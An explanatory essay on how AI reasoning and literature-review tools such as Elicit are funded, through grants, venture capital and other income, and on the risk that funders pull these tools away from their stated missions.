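# Nonprofit and venture funding for AI reasoning tools, and the risk of mission drift

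## What these tools are, who can fund them, and what counts as mission drift

An epistemic tool, also called a reasoning tool, is software meant to improve how people gather evidence, judge claims, forecast or decide. Examples include literature-review assistants, forecasting systems and claim checkers. The newer ones mostly run on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Some developers are funded by grants and others by venture capital or subscriptions, while a few started with grants and later took investors' money. A common worry about all of this funding is mission drift, which means that a tool built to help people find out what is true may end up serving whoever pays for it.

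Elicit, an assistant that finds and compares scientific studies, is a convenient example because outsiders have tested it. One of its main uses is the systematic review, which tries to collect all the research on one question and weigh it together. Lau and Golder (2025) describe the steps in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*. The user types a question, for instance whether implants or the patient's own tissue give better results in breast reconstruction after a mastectomy. The software picks the 500 most relevant papers out of more than 126 million and proposes criteria for keeping or rejecting them, which the user can edit. It then checks each paper against each criterion, records the results in a spreadsheet, extracts data and drafts a report. A team working by hand needs six to eighteen months for a review.

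In their test, Elicit missed most of the eligible studies, which a user would have trouble noticing. Across four reviews it found 39.5% of them on average, against 94.5% for the human searches. On the breast-reconstruction question, it returned 45 papers, of which 16 belonged in the review, and left out 29 of the 41 that the original reviewers had included. But 41.8% of what it returned was relevant, against 7.55% of what the human teams had to screen, and it found 11 eligible papers that those teams had missed. The searches date from February and March 2025, and the company has changed the product considerably since. Studies of such software collected in the AI Search Evidence Wiki show the same general pattern of high precision and low coverage.

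Results for extracting data from papers are better but mixed. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) measured 92% precision and recall over 30 articles. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues) found that half of Elicit's entries equalled or exceeded a human reviewer's, while the other half matched only partly or deviated.

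What the user gets from all this is mainly time. The public stands to gain something else. Agencies such as NICE, which writes treatment guidelines for England's health service, build them on systematic reviews, and while a review drags on, doctors may go on treating patients under outdated advice. A tool that makes sound reviews faster helps people who have never heard of it. (A tool that makes reviews faster by leaving out studies harms the same people.)

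### Why buyers pay for only part of the value

Economists call a good excludable if the seller can keep non-payers from using it. Access to Elicit is excludable, but a better treatment guideline is close to a public good, meaning that suppliers can't exclude anyone from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A software company that contributes to a better guideline can't charge every patient who benefits when their doctor reads it.

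As a hypothetical example, suppose a careful version of a review tool costs $200,000 more to build than a quick version. Both save review teams about the same number of hours, so the teams together would pay only $50,000 more for the careful one. But the careful version would also lead to better guidelines, which would give patients health gains worth $2 million. Building it instead of the quick version would leave society $1.85 million better off, but a company that can charge only the review teams would be $150,000 worse off.

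*Don't default to nonprofit*, an essay from Manifund, a nonprofit that runs a donation platform, says that as a general rule companies earn money only for excludable goods, and only from users who can pay. But it is fairly optimistic about epistemic tools. It includes products that help people think and research, such as Elicit, among the things an altruistic founder can sell, and leaves research for publication to nonprofits because it is a textbook public good.

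Many builders produce both kinds of good at once. They sell subscriptions, which are excludable, and publish test sets or papers on how to check a model's reasoning, which are not. Pricing affects how much of a tool is restricted to paying users. At the time of Lau and Golder's test, Elicit had a free plan but kept its systematic-review feature for the top subscription tier. Governments can also cover part of the funding gap, as when a health agency spends taxpayers' money on a licence on patients' behalf.

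Underpayment affects what kind of tool gets built, as well as how much work goes into it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an article from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that a builder's incentives shape a tool "through thousands of small design decisions", through the choice of what to optimise, and through access and pricing. This matters more for tasks such as strategic decisions, where nobody can check the result quickly or easily, than for forecasting, where anyone can eventually score the predictions. Forethought gives the example of a conceptual clarification that satisfies the reader without clarifying anything.

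### The legal forms

A nonprofit may earn revenue, but it may not distribute profits or sell shares in itself. In the United States it is usually a 501(c)(3) charity (the name comes from the tax code), and donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. Manifund calculates that this lets a donor in the 37% tax bracket give 59% more at the same after-tax cost, since 1/(1 − 0.37) is about 1.59.

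An ordinary company sells shares, and its profits belong to the shareholders, who elect the board of directors. The board hires and fires the chief executive. Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and rely on a few very large successes to make up for the losses on many failures.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is also a for-profit company with shareholders. Under the Delaware Code, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Kelly (2025) sums this up in *To Be or Not to Be a Nonprofit?* as the difference between making profits and maximising them. Manifund, however, sees little in the law that would make a PBC put the public benefit first.

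In a spin-out, a nonprofit transfers a project, staff or intellectual property to a new company, which can then sell shares. Elicit and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, both began inside nonprofits. According to Manifund, both said they spun out to be able to scale up.

| Form | Who supplies the money | What they get back | How often they decide | Who can remove the leadership |
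|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit on grants | Foundations and individual donors | Reports on the work, often a tax deduction, no ownership | Every 3 to 12 months | Its own board, which usually picks its own successors |
| Nonprofit that charges fees | Customers, often alongside donors | The service | Customers day by day, donors as above | The same kind of board |
| Ordinary company | Investors and customers | Shares for investors, the product for customers | Investors at each funding round, often a year or two apart; customers day by day | The board that shareholders elect |
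| PBC | Investors and customers | The same, plus a directors' duty to weigh the public benefit | As in an ordinary company | The board that shareholders elect |
| Spin-out | Donors before the transfer, investors after it | Donors get no shares; investors do | The donors' rhythm, then the investors' | The nonprofit's board before, the new company's board after |

The interval for donors is Manifund's estimate of the time between fundraising cycles. Delaware's general corporation law applies to PBCs except where the special PBC provisions differ, so shareholders still elect the board. The PBC and the ordinary company therefore have the same entry in the last column.

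That column covers only formal power. A foundation that supplies most of a nonprofit's budget has great influence even without a vote on its board. A board can also have formal power but be unable to enforce its decisions, as when OpenAI's nonprofit board tried and failed to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Kelly describes the mismatch behind the struggle, in which a nonprofit with two employees was overseeing a business with billions in revenue and investors as large as Microsoft.

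### Why nonprofits exist at all

Nonprofits lack the shareholders who would normally press managers to cut waste, yet they survive in industries where companies could do the same work. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 2025 article in the *Columbia Law Review*, identifies the leading economic explanation as Henry Hansmann's 1980 theory of contract failure. When buyers cannot judge the quality of what they are buying, a for-profit seller can cut corners and keep the savings. A nonprofit's manager may not pocket the surplus and so gains less by cheating, which gives buyers some reason to trust the organisation. The problem is worse for donors, since someone who pays for famine relief does not see the food delivered.

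The 29 missing papers fit this theory closely. A user who gets 45 tidy rows can't tell what is missing without redoing the review. In an older example, Northwestern University economist Burton Weisbrod reports in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Pitfalls of Profits* (2004) that for-profit nursing homes gave more than four times as many sedatives as church-run homes, although their patients were no sicker on admission. Sedatives make patients cheaper to look after, and a visiting relative may not notice that they are being used.

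Later scholars have challenged the theory in several ways. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an early reply in the *Michigan Law Review*, keeps contract failure as part of the explanation for nonprofits that serve donors, but argues that those serving customers solve a different problem. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) goes further, finding that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits and that Hansmann's followers err in comparing what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) looks for the explanation in an organisation's purpose, with attention to nonprofits that get most of their income from sales, as most hospitals and universities do.

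It seems safest to infer little about an epistemic tool from its developer's nonprofit status. That status restricts where a surplus can go, which removes one motive for cutting corners, but it doesn't make the software accurate. Someone still has to run the kind of test that Lau and Golder ran.

Nonprofit status doesn't keep commercial pressure out either. Weisbrod holds that an organisation's behaviour depends at least in part on its sources of money, whatever its legal status, and he wants nonprofits to avoid business that distracts them from supplying public goods at a loss. Manifund gives founders nearly the opposite advice, suggesting that they ask who benefits from their work and consider taking money from those who can pay. But Manifund also expects an organisation's goals to drift towards whatever its structure rewards, so the two disagree less about incentives than about how often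 paying customers want roughly what the mission requires. The overlap could be large for a literature assistant, since a drug company and a guideline panel both need to know what the trials found. It is smaller for a claim checker whose most natural customers are the people making the claims.

### What counts as drift

Weisbrod's main example is the YMCA, the American charity that runs gyms and took in $4.1 billion in 2001. Critics said it was abandoning the poor by opening well-equipped branches in rich neighbourhoods. The YMCA answered that its mission was to serve people of all incomes, and that the upscale branches often subsidised memberships for low-income families. The two sides could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the YMCA had drifted from its mission.

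*Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019), the most developed theory of mission drift, defines it as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they take it to be. Outsiders then judge separately whether the organisation is still authentic and whether it is responding to a changing world. For example, a video-rental chain that keeps to its shops while customers move online remains authentic but goes out of business because it hasn't adapted. In a shorter piece, Grimes (2019) calls the idea that new directions must do damage "a lazy and often false assumption".

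Two other parts of the theory are useful for thinking about funders. First, it distinguishes an organisation's core features, meaning the value it offers and its main customers, from peripheral ones such as suppliers or administration. Second, it predicts that organisations will change their core when they have too little or too much money, and will be most loyal to it in between. An organisation with too little depends on whoever can supply more, while one with too much indulges pet projects. Grimes and colleagues do not test this prediction in their article.

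Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, replied that the theory assumes a single mission when most organisations have several. Some organisations keep their missions in separate units, so one audience may see drift where another sees good work. Others blend them, as the YMCA said it did, which may leave outsiders with no fixed point for measuring drift. They also objected that Grimes and colleagues blur drift with strategic change. Earlier research described drift as slow, unintended and often recognised only afterwards.

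Both accounts are too narrow for judging a funded software project. A definition that rests on perception misses changes that no outsider has noticed, such as when a company retunes a ranking system without telling anyone. If drift has to be accidental, the definition also leaves out a board that deliberately changes course to get funding. A more workable definition of mission drift is a lasting change, deliberate or not, in whom an organisation serves or what it optimises, away from its stated purpose and towards whatever funds it. A pilot project for a rich client does not qualify unless it lasts, and a change that costs the organisation income almost never qualifies.

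It can still be hard to tell drift from learning. A charity might build a tool for policy forecasters, then find in trials that the forecasters ignore it but medical reviewers who borrow it make fewer errors. If the charity turns to medicine for that reason, it has changed its main users because it learned something. If it turns to medicine because drug companies pay ten times as much, and never checks whether anyone's decisions improve, it has drifted, even though the product and customers could be the same in both cases.

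Judging whether a change is mission drift requires looking at the evidence that came before it, and whether that evidence concerned the mission or only income. In practice the two overlap, because revenue is also some evidence of a tool's value. Manifund values revenue as evidence because it arrives within days and comes from people who know what they want. A builder can learn from revenue that users like the tool, but not whether it helps them reach truer conclusions. Drift is much easier to judge later if the builder writes down in advance what would count as failure of the first plan.

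### Six signs

An outsider rarely sees the board's reasoning, but can usually observe at least some of the following.

- The stated mission, in dated versions of the website, the charter and grant applications. Taken alone this is weak evidence, because an organisation can rewrite its mission to fit its conduct. Facebook's leaders announced a new mission statement after heavy public criticism of the company, as Grimes and colleagues recount.
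- The paying users. What counts is their share of revenue, since a customer page can feature universities while most of the money comes from industry. In microfinance, researchers watch for rising loan sizes as a sign that lenders have moved to wealthier clients.
- The uses served. The same drug company might use a literature assistant to look for safety problems or to prepare a sales claim, so a list of customers does not settle this.
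- What the product is tuned for. A casual user of a search tool is happy with a few good papers, while a guideline panel needs nearly all of them. If developers measure themselves by speed or by how much users like the reports, coverage can fall without anyone having decided that it should.
- The price of access, including which features the free version keeps. Weisbrod notes that few American museums or zoos charged admission before 1990, and that few had failed to introduce a fee by the time he wrote.
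- The public research released, such as papers, code, data and test sets. Subscribers have the least reason to pay for this, because they would get it anyway.

Some signs are stronger evidence of drift than others. Paying users, uses and tuning are closest to what Grimes and colleagues call the core, and a lasting shift in all three would be hard to explain as anything but drift. A price rise may only mean that computing costs went up. All six signs need a starting date to measure from. For a spin-out, the natural choice is the day before the transfer, when the nonprofit's stated purpose still governed the project and no investor held a share.

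## How grant funding works and where it fails

A nonprofit that sells no shares can still drift from its mission, because donors have their own views about what their money should buy, and an organisation that depends on one large donor tends to plan around those views. The most important donor for epistemic tools is probably Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its grant money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving describes its procedures in enough detail for an outsider to follow a grant from the first conversation to the last payment.

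### From application to renewal

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, most of its grants begin without an application. Instead, a staff member called the grant investigator usually picks out an organisation and arranges a conversation. If senior colleagues like the idea, the investigator spends one to three months asking about the planned work, the likely difficulties and what the organisation would do with grants of different sizes. This takes about 20 hours of the organisation's time. Leadership then decides, often within a week or two, and a separate legal entity runs its own checks and pays. Over 99.5% of the grants that leadership approves go through. In 2024, this last stage took a median of 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for foreign universities.

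An open call adds an initial stage to the grant process. Coefficient Giving aimed to reply to applicants to its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting and reasoning tools within six to eight weeks, before any in-depth investigation. If every stage took its stated time, an American nonprofit would wait three to six months between applying and having money to spend, although some proposals skip stages. The wait could be as long as the shortest projects in the call, which were to last six months.

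Coefficient Giving's *The Farm Animal Welfare Grantee Experience* gives the fullest account of what applicants submit. The funder's animal welfare team asks for a two-year budget, a list of the organisation's main achievements, and goals with measurable results. After paying, it checks in about every six months by phone, email or online form, and it wants formal reports only where the law requires them. To renew a grant, the organisation repeats the process and adds evidence of progress towards its old goals. The team tries to start renewals at least three months before the grant ends. An applicant may ask for more money but must also submit a budget no larger than the current one. If the team declines to renew, it often pays for one more year at the same rate so that the organisation can adjust, though it doesn't promise to.

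The paperwork is light. Twenty hours of work for a $500,000 grant comes to $25,000 an hour. Software teams probably struggle more with having to persuade the same few people again every two years, while their engineers get offers of permanent jobs elsewhere.

The restrictions on a grant depend on its type. An organisation can spend general support on anything within its charitable purpose, but a project grant comes with rules, which Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* sets out. The grantee must clear significant changes to the budget or activities with the funder, and return unspent money at the end unless it gets an extension. Indirect costs, such as rent and accounting, may not exceed 10% of direct costs at universities and usually 15% elsewhere. A nonprofit that spends $400,000 on engineers and computing for a project can therefore usually add up to $60,000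 for indirect costs.

These rules protect against some kinds of drift, since a charity can't take money for a forecasting tool and quietly build something for drug companies. They also slow down learning, because a charity whose trials show that the tool suits medical reviewers better has to go back to a funder who was interested in forecasting. The funder may well agree to the change, but the team knows before asking that the funder would have preferred a result that favored forecasting.

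### How plans bend towards the funder

The call for proposals covered AI for forecasting and AI for sound reasoning. The second area included fact-checkers, tools that trace a claim to its original source, and tests of whether models flatter their users. Coefficient judged proposals on how likely they were to succeed and how much they could improve high-stakes decisions. It expected that the people making these decisions would often be lawmakers and senior officials. Evidence of demand from such people counted in an applicant's favour, as did a clear link to global catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics. However, the funder expected only a minority of projects to work on those risks directly.

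Suppose a team has built a claim checker for local newspapers. In its grant application, it adds a paragraph saying, truthfully, that the same software could help health officials check rumours about a new virus. It then spends a month interviewing officials to show demand. The grant's goals include a trial at a health ministry, so the team next hires a biosecurity specialist, and when the grant comes up for renewal two years later, the team has to show progress with officials. Its work has shifted towards the users its funding is tied to, although nobody told it to give up on newspapers.

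This could still be a better use of the software. A funder with a view across a whole field may see needs that a small team can't, and officials in a pandemic arguably need a claim checker more than local editors do. It counts as drift because the reason for moving came from the application criteria, before anyone had evidence about which users would reach truer conclusions. (Ought, the nonprofit where Elicit began, also changed its product while it was living on grants.)

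In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger warns against thinking that a funder has all the answers and can slot grantees into its vision, "almost like subcontractors". In the same letter, he plans for more proactive grantmaking, in which staff recruit founders or help create new organisations. Berger thinks that many of the best grants came about this way, and he may be right. But some nonprofits will then start with the funder's idea as their stated purpose, so outsiders will be unable to tell whether they are following the funder or the mission.

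Dependence can also affect what people say. Nuño Sempere, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, prefaced comments on the funder's forecasting grants by saying he felt "a bit more free to speak now" because a grant related to the newsletter was not going to continue (Sempere 2026, *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*). This one person's aside doesn't show that Coefficient ever punished a critic. But grantees can hold back without any threat, which is awkward in a field whose product is supposed to be honest judgement.

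### The closure of the Forecasting Fund

Open Philanthropy launched its forecasting programme in February 2024. Tereick (2024) wrote in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* that the organisation was unsure which kinds of project were most promising and planned to try several. The programme became the Forecasting Fund, which supported forecasting platforms, AI forecasting tools, research on methods, tournaments, and efforts to get forecasts used in important decisions. The fund gave about $15.9 million in 2025.

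In December 2025 Coefficient Giving told newsletter subscribers about the call for proposals. It planned to give $8–10 million in total, typically in grants of $100,000 to $1 million for projects lasting six months to two years. Companies could apply but faced a higher bar than nonprofits. The deadline was 6 February 2026. On 25 February the funder added a notice to the call saying it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but it expected to fund fewer than it had announced. For people who had applied on the last day, the earliest promised reply was still more than three weeks away.

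The fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, just over two years after the programme's launch. That is about the length of one standard grant from the animal welfare team. Coefficient Giving gave no reason for the closure in either of its public notices. It says it still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. In March 2026 it was also still paying for courses, fellowships and conferences on AI for epistemics and forecasting, according to CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a listing from a research centre at the University of Washington. This funding helps people enter the field but doesn't pay for software.

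The move to other funds may matter more to builders than the amount of money. A forecasting tool that used to compete for grants with other forecasting tools now competes with work such as research on keeping AI systems under control. A tool for predicting hospital admissions does not obviously fit these funds. More builders will probably describe their work as AI safety, and some will probably change the work to fit that description.

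Some forecasters welcomed the closure. *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* appeared afterwards on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out which donations do the most good. Its author, the top-ranked user of the prediction site Manifold for about a year, had made similar criticisms in comments for years. The author estimates that donors connected to the movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argues that there should be results by now. Animal welfare donors can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, and a malaria charity to about 200,000 lives saved, but the author finds no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. The author suspects that forecasting gets money because it is an enjoyable game that feels like work, and argues that if forecasts were very useful, donors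 would mostly be paying teams to answer important questions, when in fact they have mostly paid for platforms and tools.

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which has received grants in the tens of millions, replied that he shared many of the concerns but that the research had informed some very important decisions, mostly in ways he couldn't make public. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and public data projects, whose benefits are also diffuse and hard to measure. He admitted to "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about whether the research would have enough impact in future. The original author answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should assume they overrate it.

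Neither side can settle this in public, because the institute has shown its confidential case studies mainly to its funders. The people who can judge the evidence therefore also decide on renewal. When a funder leaves, outsiders can't tell whether it learned that the work was failing or became interested in something else. The criticism also fits platforms and tournaments much better than it fits a fact-checker, which people can test directly. But Coefficient had included both kinds of project in one call, so the closure reduced the money for both.

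### One funder or two

A project that relies on one funder can easily underestimate its risk, because each renewal looks likely on its own. Suppose the funder has an 85% chance of renewing each year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of three renewals in a row is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%, so the project has about a 39% chance of losing its funding within three years.

If a second funder has the same odds and decides independently, the chance that both have left after three years is 0.39 × 0.39, or about 15%, so the chance that at least one remains is about 85%.

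That assumes the two funders leave independently. Let q be the chance that a given funder has left by the end of the third year, here 0.386, and let ρ be the correlation between the two departures. The chance that both have left is then q² + ρq(1 − q). Having a second funder therefore lowers the chance of having no funder left by q(1 − q)(1 − ρ), which is 24 percentage points when ρ is zero and falls linearly to zero when ρ is one.

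| Funders | At least one remains after three years | Both remain |
|---|---|---|
| One | 61% | – |
| Two, independent | 85% | 38% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 73% | 50% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 61% | 61% |

People who recommend diversification tend to leave out the drawback shown in the last column. If each funder pays half the budget, a builder with two independent funders has a 62% chance of losing at least half its money within three years. Adding the second funder makes losing the whole budget much less likely, but losing half of it more likely. A team that can carry on at half size is better off with two funders. A team that can't, perhaps because it needs a minimum number of engineers to keep the software running, gains little unless either funder would cover the other's share.

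### Donors whose wealth moves together

In 2026, a grantee's second funder often holds the same assets as its first. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic venture of eBay's founder, took a stake in Anthropic in 2024 (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*, 2025). Much of the new money that AI safety groups hope for also belongs to the staff and founders of AI companies.

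Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes where its charitable money is supposed to come from. The company has put 5% of its shares into a fund of its own. Staff have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, and the company matches each pledged share with up to three more. All of this was worth about $156 billion at $95 a share, roughly the price early on the first day of trading. Two trading days later, the shares closed at $87.64 and the total had fallen to $144 billion. That drop of about $12 billion is more than ten times the smallest budget that would count as large in this field.

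Little of this money is available to pay engineers yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders intend to give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but they must wait longer. The company's prospectus describes their pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

Forecasts for the whole sector are just as conditional. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Berger talks of around $40 billion a year in new giving if Anthropic and OpenAI both list and the new donors spend 10% of their assets annually, or half that if they spend 5%. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concludes that independent scrutiny of the leading AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that the budgets of the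 people checking these companies will rise and fall with the companies' share prices.

Shared advice links donors too. According to a Coefficient call on AI governance, reproduced by the grants directory Granted AI, more than 20 other philanthropists want to hear about grants that Coefficient recommends. Each gives far less than Coefficient and usually considers only a narrow subset of its recommendations. If Coefficient and three of these donors fund a nonprofit and Coefficient changes its mind about it, the other three will probably hear.

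Effective altruists have faced a similar risk before. A post from the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Open Philanthropy*, recalls a sudden influx of money from the FTX Future Fund, which gave several small projects much larger grants than their initial ones. The money came from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which collapsed in November 2022. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) notes that the movement is still dealing with the consequences. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare nonprofit, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. That lesson doesn't fully cover the present case, because a grantee could have five funders whose money all depends on the same company's share price.

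So far, though, funding has grown. Coefficient Giving reports that its grants for technical AI safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, as Smith reports. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data and research on AI progress, got $22.7 million in October 2026, nearly as much as the $25.1 million it received from Coefficient in eight earlier grants over four years.

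Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, and Coefficient supplied about 96% of the donated money for which Epoch gives an amount. Most of it was general support, which leaves Epoch free to choose its own research. Coefficient also kept giving after former Epoch staff had founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so it doesn't seem to drop a grantee over a single embarrassment. But if Coefficient stopped giving, no other donor on the list could come close to replacing it.

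Epoch also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, which appears to double its risk. Epoch argues that if AI advances quickly, the shares should rise just as the public most needs good data about AI. This argument is reasonable for an organisation that tracks AI, and it partly justifies the wider dependence on AI wealth. It works less well for a literature-review assistant, because doctors need sound guidelines whatever happens to AI stocks. Share prices can also fall for reasons unrelated to technical progress. Canelakes records that Anthropic's shares lost 1.4% on 23 November 2026, while the Nasdaq index gained about 6%.

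Other grantmakers are also planning around the expected money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which started in 2017, is closing. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund had few competitors in AI safety when it began and that several other funders now make large numbers of grants there. Its parent organisation, EA Funds, is replacing it with a Transformative AI Fund that covers forecasting and promises quick, early grants with tolerance for failure. This is good news for new builders, but the new fund is openly betting that a lot of philanthropic money will arrive soon, so its grantees may struggle to find a second, larger grant if the money is late.

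While grants are large, a builder's best protection is probably to save some of the money. A builder with a year's budget in the bank has a year to adjust if a grant isn't renewed. Only general support allows this, since grantees have to return unspent money from project grants.

### Income that needs neither donors nor shares

Nonprofits can also charge for their services. Manifund takes a 5% fee, so a $200,000 donation through its platform would bring it $10,000. A fee like this rewards moving a lot of money. Project quality affects the income from it only indirectly, through whether donors return, and that income falls when donations fall.

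Epoch sells research, and its clients have included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the investment firm Bridgewater. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, because otherwise its donors would be subsidising its clients, and it uses the profits mainly to pay for public research. Before taking on a project, Epoch asks whether it can publish the work and whether it will have full editorial independence. These are sensible questions, since a client pays for the answer to its own question and has no particular reason to want it published. Some of these clients are AI companies, which may spend less on consultants when their shares lose value.

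Government contracts are funded by tax revenue, which is a steadier source because it depends much less on any one company. Epoch AI has advised the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the EU's AI Office. An agency that uses an epistemic tool to make policy is close to the ideal user, and its payments reward answering the questions officials have. But the agency may want the work to stay private. Epoch AI cites consulting for governments on sensitive topics as an example of work it can't always publish.

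A prize pays whoever produces a particular result. *Turning risk appetite into impact* describes one that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran in 2026 for blog posts on how to spend possibly hundreds of billions of dollars on making AI go well. A prize for an epistemic tool might go to the first system that finds 95% of the eligible studies in 50 systematic reviews that the organisers have kept secret. This would reward entrants for reaching 95%, but not for making the software easy to use or maintaining it afterwards. Entrants would also have to fund their own work until someone won. Impact markets try to solve this funding problem by letting investors fund a project early, in the hope that a donor will buy the results later. Manifund's platform grew out of such a market for forecasting grants.

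In an advance purchase commitment, a buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a standard. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion this way to get pneumococcal vaccines made for poor countries. For a review assistant, health agencies could promise to buy 500 licences at $2,000 a year if the software passes a blind test of coverage. Ordinary subscribers are unlikely to pay enough for coverage because it is the quality they have most trouble judging, as Elicit's missing papers showed. The careful review tool in the earlier example would have left its maker $150,000 worse off, but it becomes worth building once the agencies promise more than that.

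Prizes and purchase commitments need a test that everyone accepts in advance. This works for forecasting and literature search, but it is hard to see what the test would be for a tool that helps a minister think through a strategy. Prizes and purchase commitments also pay only after the work is done, so somebody has to cover salaries until then.

Investors are willing to do that, and with much larger sums than most foundations. Stella Biderman, who runs the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a prominent venture capitalist promised to raise $100 million for the lab, more than 30 times its annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status. Biderman declined, but foundations still ask how they can know the lab won't "pull an OpenAI".

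## What venture investors need from a company

A venture capital fund can pay a company's salaries for years before the product earns much, because it expects a few very large successes to cover its many losses. Its managers raise the money from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and have about a decade to turn the fund's shares into cash. Usually the company lists on a stock exchange, a larger company buys it, or the fund writes the investment off. Managers with poor results often can't raise another fund.

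Venture investors usually aim for each investment to return ten times the money invested within five years, according to *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013), a ruling from the Delaware court that hears many disputes about American companies. A tenfold return in five years is growth of about 58% a year.

### How skewed the returns are

Few investments come close to that target. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, looked at American startups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss for the investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but they produced about half of all the money returned. The figures are partly estimates, since many sales had no published price. The best-known success is Google, in which Sequoia Capital bought a stake for $12.5 million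 in 1999 that was worth more than $4 billion by 2005.

*Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* (Farina, Arpaia and colleagues, 2023) describes returns with a curve that fits several datasets reasonably well. In its simplest form, the chance that an investment returns at least x times its cost is (x/0.35)^−1.05. That is about 33% for getting the money back, 6% for five times the money, 3% for ten times and 0.5% for fifty times. A return five times as large is only about five times as rare, so the few enormous wins contribute about as much to total returns as the more common moderate ones.

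Farina and colleagues, who work at a venture firm, also simulated what happens when returns have a ceiling. If no investment could return more than 50 times its cost, a fund's chance of doubling its money rose until it owned about 40 companies and then fell, because the winners could no longer cover the growing number of losers. A research tool that could return at most five times its cost is far below that ceiling, so a fund can own a few such companies but can't rely on them. According to a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital*, the big winners of good funds return around 20 times their cost, and those of great funds almost 70 times.

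Investors also struggle to tell which companies will be the big winners. Kerr and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.1 between the scores that partners at one successful firm gave their investments at the start and the eventual returns. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) compared investors' portfolios with portfolios drawn at random from companies of the same year, region and industry, and found that the real portfolios were no more likely to do extremely well. If investors can't pick the winners, it makes sense for them to want every company to have some chance of becoming huge.

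Knicker and colleagues had no data on profits, so they measured success by how much more a company raised in its next round than in the current one. A company that raised nothing within three years scored zero. A literature assistant that broke even and never needed more money would therefore get the same score as one that went bankrupt. They acknowledge this problem but think a missing round is usually a bad sign, because investors finance companies to grow towards a sale or a stock-market listing rather than to make an early profit.

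In CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), Scott Shane, a business professor who also runs a venture fund, argues that investors should work harder on paying less and avoiding losses instead of concentrating on huge wins. He reports that about 90% of early-stage investors do worse after fees than a fund that tracks the Nasdaq index. Shane imagines 100 investments of $1 million each. Sixty return nothing, 25 return 1.8 times their cost, ten return five times, four return 18 times and one returns 50 times. (These add up to $217 million, although the article gives $260 million.) If six of the failures returned 1.8 times their cost instead, the fund would gain $10.8 million, compared with $5 million from a 10% better chance of the 50-fold winner.

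A modest success can look poor next to a gamble. Suppose a company can either settle for a certain return of 1.8 times the investment, or try for growth that has a 5% chance of returning 50 times the investment and a 95% chance of ending the company. The gamble returns 2.5 times the investment on average, and a fund with 100 companies can judge such bets by their average return. But the people who rely on the company's tool would have a 95% chance of losing it.

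### The arithmetic of Elicit's 2025 round

Elicit sold $22 million of shares at a $100 million valuation in 2025, in a round led by the venture firms Spark Capital and Footwork. The company didn't say whether the $100 million included the new money. The buyers got 22% of the company if it did, or 18% if the new money brought the valuation to $122 million.

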